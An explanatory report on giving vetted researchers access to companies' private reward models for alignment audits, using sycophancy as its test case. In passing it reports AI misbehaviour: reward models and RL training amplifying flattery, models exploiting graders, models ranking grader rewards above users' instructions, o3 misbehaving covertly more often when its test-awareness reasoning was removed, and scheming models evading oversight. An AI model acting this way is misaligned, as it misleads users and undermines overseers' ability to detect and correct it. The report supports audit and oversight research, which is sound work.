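# Controlled researcher access to proprietary reward models for alignment audits

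## What a reward model is and what an auditor would want from it

A reward model scores a language model's answers. AI developers use these scores to train the language model, adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The language model therefore tends to learn whatever the reward model scores highly. The leading AI companies sell access to their finished language models but keep their reward models private.

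That privacy hinders alignment audits, which are systematic investigations of whether a model has, or was trained towards, objectives its developers did not intend. The reward model is the closest thing to a record of what the training encouraged. Could vetted researchers (outsiders admitted after checks on identity, competence, conflicts of interest and purpose) examine it without taking away valuable know-how or making the scores easier to game? There is almost no public record of anyone trying this with a company's private reward model, so most of the evidence comes from similar cases, such as public reward models, companies' accounts of their own reward models, and other industries that let outsiders see secrets.

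One narrow, concrete question for an auditor is whether a reward model scores flattery higher than correction. It is a fair test of access because the behaviour is familiar, the harm is easy to see, and a company's assurance is not enough to answer it.

### From pairs of answers to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps in the classic RLHF recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data (records of which of two answers a person preferred) and train a reward model on it. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

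Labellers often judge a single pair at a time, but developers can also draw many pairs from one ranking. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model began as a language model. The researchers removed the final layer, which turns internal values into words, and trained the rest to give a single number for each prompt and answer.

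The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose a user mentions that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with a quiz. Answer A compliments the user's general knowledge and helps without correcting the mistake. Answer B first points out that the capital is Canberra. If the reward model gives A 2.0 and B 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that the flattering answer will beat the correct one about 73% of the time.

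Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the labellers' recorded choices. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the labeller chose. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose the flattering answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the correction, and training changes the scores more in the second case. Over many such pairs, the gap between the scores settles where the predictions match the recorded choices. If 73 in 100 labellers pick the flattering answer, a gap of about 1.0 is correct by the only standard training uses, which is how well the model predicts their choices.

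The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so an auditor learns nothing from a single score of 2.0. The auditor needs scores for at least two answers to the same prompt, and preferably for many.

The auditor also can't rely on a count of the labellers' votes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the average log-odds matters instead. A pair's log-odds is the score gap that would explain its result. For example, ten pairs might each set a flattering answer against a correction. In nine of them, 60% of labellers pick the flattery. In the tenth, where the flattery would be dangerous, only 1% do. Flattery gets 54% of the votes overall, but the implied score gap is +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average slightly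 favours correction. The preference data alone can therefore mislead an auditor about what the reward model learned, even when the formula fits the labellers perfectly.

To test for flattery, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored all of them with public reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher for a substantial minority, roughly 30 to 40%.

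The tendency to favor validation looks even weaker in the preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three public collections and finds that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, the size of the effect differed between collections, and the largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. An auditor who measured only how much a reward model favors agreement would wrongly flag many models as sycophantic, so the test has to use prompts on which the user is wrong.

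The best public evidence about private reward models comes from a company studying its own. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a system to write plain-language scoring criteria that reproduce a reward model's choices. One reward model was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The criteria recovered from it favour accepting the user's premise over questioning it, and a confident tone that confirms the user's view. A second, trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, leaned towards accuracy and directness. Two reward models at the same company can therefore differ in whether they reward flattery. The criteria for the ordinary-user model matched its choices on about 76% of pairs held back for testing, so they may have missed some of its preferences.

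### From the score to the finished model

The model in training is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy produces answers, receives scores, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Left to itself it would chase the score wherever that led, so developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used one. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, the policy maximises

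average score − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the ideal case this has an exact solution: the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score).

In the quiz example, suppose the starting model flatters 30% of the time and corrects 70% of the time, with the same score gap of 1.0. The trained policy flatters 54% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 2, and about 90% at β = 3, so a modest preference in the reward model becomes the policy's usual behavior. The result also depends on the starting model. One that flatters only 1% of the time reaches just 7% at β = 2, because training can only amplify what the policy already sometimes does.

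Developers can also use the score without further training. In best-of-n selection, the model generates n answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With the same 30% starting rate of flattery, and if flattering answers always score higher, the chance of selecting a flattering answer is 1 − 0.7^n, which is 76% for four answers and over 99% for sixteen.

Actual scores are spread out, so an auditor also wants scores for many answers per prompt, including the highest-scoring ones. Under strong optimisation, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can dominate, even if the average flattering answer scores below the average correction. An auditor who sees only averages could therefore approve a reward model that later trains a model to flatter users.

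Measurements of this kind predict behaviour, at least for public reward models. Shapira and colleagues split their prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-n with increasing n. Flattery rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction.

### What supplies the reward in 2026

Reward now often comes partly or entirely from sources other than a model trained on human preferences, the source assumed so far. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers. "Grader" is a useful general term for anything that assigns reward in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers three sources of reward: human feedback, answers that a program can verify, and rubrics that a language model applies.

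A program that checks answers is the simplest of these. It runs a test suite on code or compares a number with a known solution. It needs no labellers, but it cannot score open-ended writing such as a condolence letter. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check.

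Many of the methods in between use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a language model scores an answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the standard form: score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, accuracy and warmth. The flattering answer scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and the blunt correction scores 1 and 0.2. With equal weights, the correction wins by 0.60 to 0.50. If the weight on accuracy drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and the weight on warmth rises to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.60 to 0.52, even though the rubric's wording is the same. An auditor would therefore need the weights as well as the criteria to tell whether the rubric favors flattery. The auditor would also need to know which language model did the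 scoring, since the result depends on both the rubric's wording and how the model interprets it.

Some systems have no separate reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model family, describes rule-based checkers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For harder tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional scoring model. It wrote rubric-guided training data and used the policy itself as the judge, so that training improved its judging and its answering together. An auditor seeking DeepSeek's reward model for these tasks would therefore need the policy and the rubrics. Direct preference optimisation, another family of methods, updates the policy straight from preference pairs, so the pairs are the only thing to inspect.

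A company may also use many graders at once, and an obscure one may cause the problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, and one reward signal stood out. That signal, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality.

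The method there is the flattery test with a different word, and it worked because the investigators could look at all the signals. A vetted researcher with full access to only the company's general-purpose preference model might well have reported no problem. Outsiders generally cannot tell how a closed company's total reward is divided among graders, so they cannot say how much an audit of the trained reward model alone would miss. An access request for only "the reward model" is therefore probably too narrow. It should cover every grader and the rules that combine their scores.

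### Kinds and levels of access

Auditors usually classify access by how far inside the system it lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds. The paper is about AI systems in general, so the application to reward models below is this report's extension.

With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. For a reward model, this means submitting a prompt and an answer and receiving a score, which is enough to run the flattery test. If the company reports only which of two answers scored higher, the auditor can count how often the flattering answer wins but cannot see by how much, and that margin determines how strongly training will push a model toward flattery.

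Grey-box access adds some internal values. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the weights (the numbers the model learned), the activations (the values it computes for a particular input) and the gradients (how its output would shift if the weights changed slightly), and lets the auditor retrain the model. An auditor could then search for the inputs that the reward model overrates most, instead of guessing them, and could look for an internal feature that tracks agreement with the user. Casper and colleagues also describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the company's system but cannot copy the model's weights.

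Outside-the-box access covers a model's training data, code, documentation and internal test results. It is at least as important as access to the model itself. An auditor can establish from scores that a reward model prefers flattery, but is more likely to find the reason in the preference data and the instructions to labellers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people then reward agreement with their own mistakes. An auditor could not learn from queries whether a company collects its data that way, but might learn it from a page of documentation.

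*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to turn these kinds of access into a standard. It proposes three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the ones before it, and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The last column of the table is an analogy and is not part of the proposal.

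| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Rough equivalent for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including to training snapshots and to versions without harmlessness training | Basic facts such as the system prompt and the topics excluded from training; at least 20 business days | Scores for the auditor's own prompts and answers |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control of sampling, probabilities of output words | Detailed account of the company's own test methods; at least 20 business days | Separate scores from each grader and for each criterion |
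| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor sets, full access to safety classifiers | Breakdown of datasets, full internal reports; more than 20 business days | Weights and gradients of the reward model, preference data, labelling instructions |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible for companies today. They also note that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

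Their subject is whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack. What rewarded the model in training hardly matters for that purpose, so their lists of access do not include reward models. A company could therefore meet every AL3 requirement without showing anyone its reward model. The closest item is the safety classifier, a separate model that reads text and flags harmful content, which AL3 would let auditors test on its own. Including it implies that auditors may need to examine a component apart from the product, and a reward model is a similar kind of component. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has a broader list, which ranges from model weights to board minutes. It includes training documentation but not reward models, and it mentions scoring rubrics only among the materials for evaluating a model.

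### What could go wrong, and three positions

Companies hesitate to grant access because of three risks. The first is capability leakage, in which outsiders gain something that helps them build or improve a competing model. For example, they might use the reward model's outputs to build a working copy of it.

The second is gaming, which means earning a good score or audit result without the quality it is supposed to measure. For example, someone who knows that a grader rewards a confident tone can write confidently without checking their claims. Companies can game audits too. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the black-box tests in advance can fix the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

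The remaining danger is to the people who supplied the preference data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that about half of OpenAI's labellers in one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Aggregate figures like these are harmless, but the underlying records can be harmful because they show how particular workers judged particular answers, sometimes on political or personal subjects. If a company collects comparisons from users of its product, the records may also contain what those users typed.

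People disagree about access to reward models because they weigh these dangers differently. Some would open the models to vetted researchers because, they argue, nobody can properly check what a system was trained towards without seeing what rewarded it. Others would keep them inside the company, whose staff can run the same tests and publish the findings without adding to the risk of leaks and gaming. A third group would let researchers use the reward model only on machines they do not control, with technical limits on what they can run on it and what they can take away.

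## The case for opening reward models to researchers

In 2023 Nathan Lambert, whose later book is the source of the three-step account of RLHF above, used his newsletter, Interconnects, to ask OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models. Researchers would use an API to send text to a model on the company's machines and receive the result.

Lambert argued that reinforcement learning extracts everything the reward model contains and uses it to reshape the base model, so the reward model influences everything users read. Yet it was the one part of the process that outsiders had never been able to study in depth. He also expected companies to rely less on labellers and more on users' behaviour, judging an answer by whether the user closed the tab, paused for a long time or clicked "regenerate". Users can't easily tell whether a company has done this.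 His smaller worry was that a company could use its reward model to pick the best of many answers before reporting a benchmark score.

Lambert's most contestable claim is that reward models "seem to have less intellectual property risk than the base models". People were already training other models on answers from GPT-4 and Claude, and using both products to rank answers. A rival that can pay to have Claude judge its training data has less reason to want Anthropic's reward model. In the same post, though, Lambert wondered whether companies kept reward models closed because access would make their products easy to copy, and he measured neither possibility.

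Later evidence gives the claim some support. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that RLHF can give significantly worse results when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. A company's reward model may therefore be worth less to a competitor with its own base model than to the company. Lambert had already guessed in June 2023 that a "strong need for matching distributions" explained why so few companies had released reward models (quoted in Buteau, *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*).

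Part of what Lambert wanted now exists. *RewardBench* (2024) gave researchers a public set of test questions for reward models, and Malik and colleagues ran its successor on more than 100 models. The RewardBench leaderboard has even included closed models, such as "Cohere May 2024", which appears in the early version in Walker's *What is RewardBench?* (2024). But an auditor who has only a model's score on fixed questions can't test for something new, such as whether the model prefers flattery to correction. There is still almost no public record of a leading company letting outsiders put their own questions to the reward model behind a product.

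### From disclosure to direct access

Other researchers began by asking for information. Casper and colleagues' 2023 survey of RLHF's problems listed what companies should disclose when they use the method for high-stakes systems. They wanted companies to disclose the reward model's loss function (the penalty that training minimises) and how they handle disagreement between labellers. If a company treats disagreement as noise, its reward model can capture the majority's preferences and suppress everyone else's. They also wanted companies to report how they had evaluated the reward model, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail).

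Much of the list covers how the company chose and trained its labellers, which examples it showed them, what kind of judgement it asked for and how it checked their work. The rest covers tests of the policy, earlier audits, the failures the company expects and its plans for dealing with them. Casper and colleagues thought companies could often describe safety measures publicly without revealing how to build anything. Where they couldn't, auditors could receive the details in private. The weakness of this proposal is that the company writes the reports. If it never tested for flattery, it has no result to report, and a reader may assume that tests found no problem.

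In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need their own access and that black-box queries are not enough. An auditor limited to queries can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so finding no failures is weak evidence that none exist. Nor can an auditor who queries a finished product study an output filter separately from the model behind it, or trace a fault to its source. By extension, the same problem applies to a reward model, because the auditor sees its effects only after training has mixed them with everything else.

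Their own example, which is close to the flattery test, is an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Queries can only produce examples for or against this suspicion. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them, and if no classifier can do it, the model is probably not tailoring its answers that way. Auditors will rarely get this reassurance in practice, because a capable model's activations probably encode the user's politics whether or not the model panders to them. A classifier can also fail simply because it is weak.

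Casper and colleagues also answer the objection about leaks. Auditors could use restricted interfaces or work on the company's premises, under confidentiality terms like those in financial auditing. Employees may pose the greater risk, they argue, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. They think developers also resist for other reasons, because a thorough audit can expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so damage a company's reputation or create legal liability. A shallow audit avoids this and can still earn the system undeserved trust.

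Black-box tests have since become harder to rely on. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) discusses models that recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, studied o3 with its developer, OpenAI. When they removed the passages in which o3 reasoned about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's own evaluators, including activations and the model's raw reasoning, though it does not ask for access to reward models. A conventional reward model would probably be easier to test, because nothing in its training rewards it for looking good to an auditor. That may not be true of a general-purpose language model that applies a rubric.

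### What safety researchers lacked

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish what access researchers need. In April 2023 they collected 66 AI safety papers, 30 from five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) and 36 that cited those 30. They recorded how each paper's authors had accessed the models they studied.

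| How the authors reached the model | Alignment | Evaluation | Interpretability | Robustness | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own organisation's model | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| An open model | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| A company's API | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| A mixture of these | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

None of the 19 alignment papers used a company's API. Almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning a model, which requires more access than ordinary queries provide. Industry researchers relied on their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers, while academics did so in one of 18. The sample leans towards company research because the search began with company publications. It also includes only finished papers, so it leaves out projects that nobody could carry out.

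The study's 12 interviews partly make up for this. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, said that access strongly affected which projects they took on. Eight said companies told them too little about the models. One explained that a worrying behaviour is hard to interpret without the training data, because it might come straight from the data or the model might have generalised it on its own. Researchers who guess how a model was trained can get it wrong. Bucknall and Trager cite one who published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed the model had gone through RLHF, and then heard from several credible sources that it hadn't.

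Not every interviewee needed more access, and those who measured models' behaviour said that plenty of useful work remained possible with ordinary queries. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommend giving each project the minimum access it needs and reserving sensitive access for researchers who have earned trust, perhaps with an independent board deciding each case. Their categories of access do not list reward models separately, so the study supports opening reward models only by analogy. The analogy is closest where researchers lack information about training. For example, a researcher who finds that a chatbot flatters its users can't tell whether the company rewarded it for doing so.

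### Assessing the training run

In 2026 Alex Meinke of Apollo Research argued that third parties should routinely assess training runs as well as finished models. He is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A finished model can escape detection if it misbehaves only when nobody will notice and if nobody can interpret its reasoning. Meinke expects the same model to be easier to catch during training, before it has learned where oversight is weak. Early in training, it also has to spell out reasoning that it later does silently. If developers respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on tidier examples, they remove the evidence but perhaps not the goal.

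Developers have weak incentives to look for this. They mostly study training to fix faults that affect the product, and Meinke's impression is that their alignment teams are short of time. Even a developer that searched thoroughly and found nothing would struggle to convince others, because the evidence is confidential. An outside assessor could examine that evidence and publish only the conclusion.

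Meinke divides the assessments into three tiers:

- Checkpoint tests examine versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run the outsider's tests itself, or let the outsider query those versions directly and adapt the tests along the way.
- Data inspections cover the material that shaped the model. In rising order of sensitivity, this means example answers for the model to imitate, then training tasks and reward models, then records of the model's attempts at those tasks.
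- Process reviews examine a log of what the developer noticed during training and what it did in response.

An auditor would want the training log as well as the final reward model, because the reward model alone won't show how the developer responded when a model learned to exploit the grader. The developer may have repaired the grader and restarted from an earlier point, or added training data meant to overwrite the behavior.

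Meinke takes secrecy more seriously than Lambert did. He says deep inspection touches "some of the most sensitive IP in the world". He thinks developers can protect material that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, by keeping the analysis on their own computers and limiting how much leaves them. An algorithmic detail that fits in a sentence is harder to protect because an assessor can remember it. The usual safeguard there is a confidentiality agreement. He suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

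Lambert told companies that outside access would help them make their models more robust, and Casper and colleagues said deeper audits would help developers fix faults. Meinke also doubts this. He argues that developers already have the advantage in finding the faults they care about, so outsiders matter most for the faults developers have less reason to look for. If he is right, companies are unlikely to open their reward models out of self-interest.

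The argument depends on the premise that scheming is detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect afterwards. Meinke says he is very uncertain about this and puts the probability at more than about 50%. He thinks the practice would be worth establishing even if the premise were merely plausible, but that it would be unnecessary if there were reliable tools for reading a model's internals. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in making them standard.

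For a behaviour like flattery, Meinke's argument supports access less than it first appears to. He accepts that when testers can easily bring out a behaviour, they should test the final model and needn't care how training produced it, and flattery is usually easy to bring out. The reward model would still help explain where the flattery came from, and it might expose preferences that nobody had thought to test for in the product.

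### Vetted access, public release and open substitutes

None of these proposals requires companies to publish their reward models. Lambert wanted an interface for researchers, Bucknall and Trager wanted access to depend on trust, and Meinke expects assessors to sign confidentiality agreements. Public release is a stronger demand. The scientific argument for it is that other researchers can repeat the work, and the model remains available after the company replaces it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes how closed models threaten the validity of several types of scientific claim, and how far open weights and other remedies would help. Vetted access gives up some of these benefits, and Bucknall and Trager concede that confidentiality could limit what researchers publish.

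Some developers, including the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, already release reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and there were about 128,000 possible answers for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma. The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer. When the researchers searched longer answers, they found systematically low scores for references to some identity groups, possibly a side effect of training against harmful text. The one-token search needs only scores, so researchers could repeat it on a private reward model through an interface that allowed enough queries.

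Researchers have also used open models to study values and style. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that every reward model it tested preferred wordier, more formal and harder-to-read answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made from 1,000 real comparisons in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that picks the longer answer in these pairs is probably rewarding appearance.

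Malik and colleagues included closed products such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in their tests, prompting them to act as judges. Most of the 1,865 prompts ask a model to pick the one correct answer out of four. The results show outsiders how a product judges answers when asked to, but the company may use quite different graders in training.

### Whether the findings carry over

Open reward models complicate the case for access to proprietary ones. If the two are very similar, researchers can study the open models instead. If not, the experiments showing that reward model audits work may not apply to proprietary models, since nearly all of those experiments used open ones.

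There are good reasons to expect reward models to differ. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models based on Llama or Gemma. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while Gemma-based models favoured words about love and relationships. The ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five relationship words and no achievement words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models. The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings, and the difference was surprisingly durable. The leading companies presumably start from their own unreleased base models, so outsiders can't infer which biases their reward models inherited. OpenAI's study of its own models showed that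 even two reward models at one company can score flattery differently.

A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* predicts results better, especially for best-of-n selection, but its scores still can't identify the best reward model for a particular policy.

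*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a reward model that improves one policy can damage another, even when every standard ranking benchmark gives the same result in both cases. The proof holds the reward model, the true quality of the answers and the auditor's test set fixed, and varies only the starting policy. A vetted researcher who received a proprietary reward model's scores, but nothing about the policy it was training, could not tell from these benchmarks whether training would improve or damage that policy. An access request should therefore cover the starting policy as well.

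Methods developed on public reward models carry over to private ones better than measurements do. The one-word search would run on a private reward model without changes, and if open models consistently prefer long, formal answers, it is worth checking whether a company's own model does too. But the share of prompts on which public reward models favoured agreement is not an estimate for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Getting that figure requires querying those companies' reward models, which at present almost only employees can do.

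## The case for keeping reward models inside the company

The leading companies have said little in public about why they keep reward models private, so readers must infer their case from documents about secrets, security and outside testing in general. A developer might argue that a reward model records what the company thinks good work is, and that this was expensive to work out because experts had to write criteria, labellers had to compare answers, and staff had to discard versions that trained bad models. A rival who saw the reward model could avoid that expense, and each outsider with access is another person someone could hack, bribe or hire. If an outsider published a flaw, people could exploit it before the company had retrained its model. The developer might also argue that the staff who built the training system understand it better than a visitor would after six weeks.

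### What an outsider could remember

In an update on its voluntary commitments before the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls among its protections for "training environments and high value algorithmic secrets". The phrase doesn't mention reward models, but in reinforcement learning the grader is usually part of the training environment.

The argument from secrecy is strongest for rubrics. In the earlier example, a slightly lower weight on accuracy was enough to make the flattering answer score highest. A company might need many training runs to find the right weight, and an outsider could remember it after one glance. Nobody can memorise the billions of parameters in a trained reward model. So secrecy is a strong reason not to show an auditor the rubric, but a much weaker reason not to let the auditor submit answers and see the scores.

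Companies already use contracts to protect information that people remember. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. That exception would cover a rubric, but to enforce it OpenAI would have to find out that someone had used the rubric.

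Another excerpt would cause trouble for an audit because it treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything an assessor discovers by using them. For most models, this restriction eases when the model is released. A company never releases its reward model, so the scores would stay confidential indefinitely unless OpenAI approved their publication. But OpenAI has published plain-language criteria recovered from two of its reward models, which suggests that it doesn't consider every description of what a grader rewards secret.

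### Distillation and the fear of copying

Recent events have made companies more worried about copying through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, including some in which Claude graded answers against rubrics and so served as a reward model for DeepSeek's own training.

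In a joint September advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies say that Moonshot and MiniMax extracted reinforcement learning, among other capabilities, and that distillation made development much faster and cheaper.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It says that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. The agencies and Anthropic both accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. The larger dispute is over how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. Reuters' *China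 taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

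The most relevant evidence on reward models is DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader, which supports both sides of the argument. A rival wanted a better grader enough to break the rules, but it could get one from an ordinary product, as Lambert had argued in 2023. DeepSeek presumably wrote the rubrics itself, in which case it gained Claude's judgement but learned nothing about Anthropic's criteria. None of the campaigns in either document relied on a vetted researcher.

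A research access programme with careless vetting would be an obvious target for fraudsters. Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup schemes, and that it now checks applicants to these more strictly.

Companies also can't easily tell an audit from an attack by its traffic. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow capability, and a thorough flattery test would look much the same. Repeating the one-word search on a Llama-based reward model would take about 128,000 scores, not far short of DeepSeek's total number of exchanges, though each would be far shorter. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. If a company mistook an auditor for a distiller, the auditor might unknowingly collect false results. This makes vetting more useful to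 both sides, because a company that knows who is asking has no reason to alter its responses.

### Security, and time to fix what auditors find

The security objection applies to any kind of internal access. It became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by outside parties. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the cyber classifiers to measure what the model could do. These incidents have little bearing on a conventional reward model, which takes in text, returns a number, and has no tools for breaking into anything. The danger with a reward model is that someone could steal it, whether an employee or a visitor.

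OpenAI already has a procedure for admitting visitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work in OpenAI's offices from December 2026. OpenAI approves each person, can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest, and supplies their devices. Access to a reward model would need the same precautions and perhaps a few more.

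The fear that people will exploit published flaws also applies less to reward models than to safety filters. Anyone can immediately try a published way around a safety filter, but users normally can't submit answers to a reward model. Knowing that it favours a confident tone therefore gives them little that they couldn't learn by testing the finished product. The policy, which is the model being trained, exploits the flaw during training whether or not anyone publishes it. An exception would be a company that also used the reward model to choose among answers in its live product.

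OpenAI's principles for third-party assessment would give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) in The Next Web. Fixing a reward model may take longer than fixing a filter, because the company has to repair the reward model and then retrain any model that learned from it. That is a reason to negotiate a longer delay before publication, but it doesn't justify refusing access.

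### Who understands the training system

OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss would be hard for outsiders to repeat. Before releasing the model's weights publicly, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be dangerous to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. The experiments needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs", so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to the assessors' comments.

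Part of a reward model audit would have the same problem. Training a new policy against the reward model to see what the policy learns takes a lot of computing power and knowledge of the company's systems, so an outsider might only be able to review the company's own experiment. The argument from expertise doesn't apply to the flattery test, however, because scoring prepared answers is far easier, and university researchers routinely do it with public reward models.

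Insiders can also miss questions they should ask, however much they know. OpenAI itself says that outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation". In a report that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic similarly said that no single research team can explore all the productive ideas for designing alignment tests.

### What companies offer in place of access

Companies that keep their graders private still publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A reader can usefully compare such a document with the finished model, but the graders may reward something other than what the document describes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recalls earlier joint work with OpenAI on this gap. As reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly put what their graders rewarded ahead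 of users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A specification would be more valuable to an auditor who could run the grader and check whether its scores agreed with the text.

The instructions to the people who produce training data would help explain a disagreement. OpenAI doesn't disclose them, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

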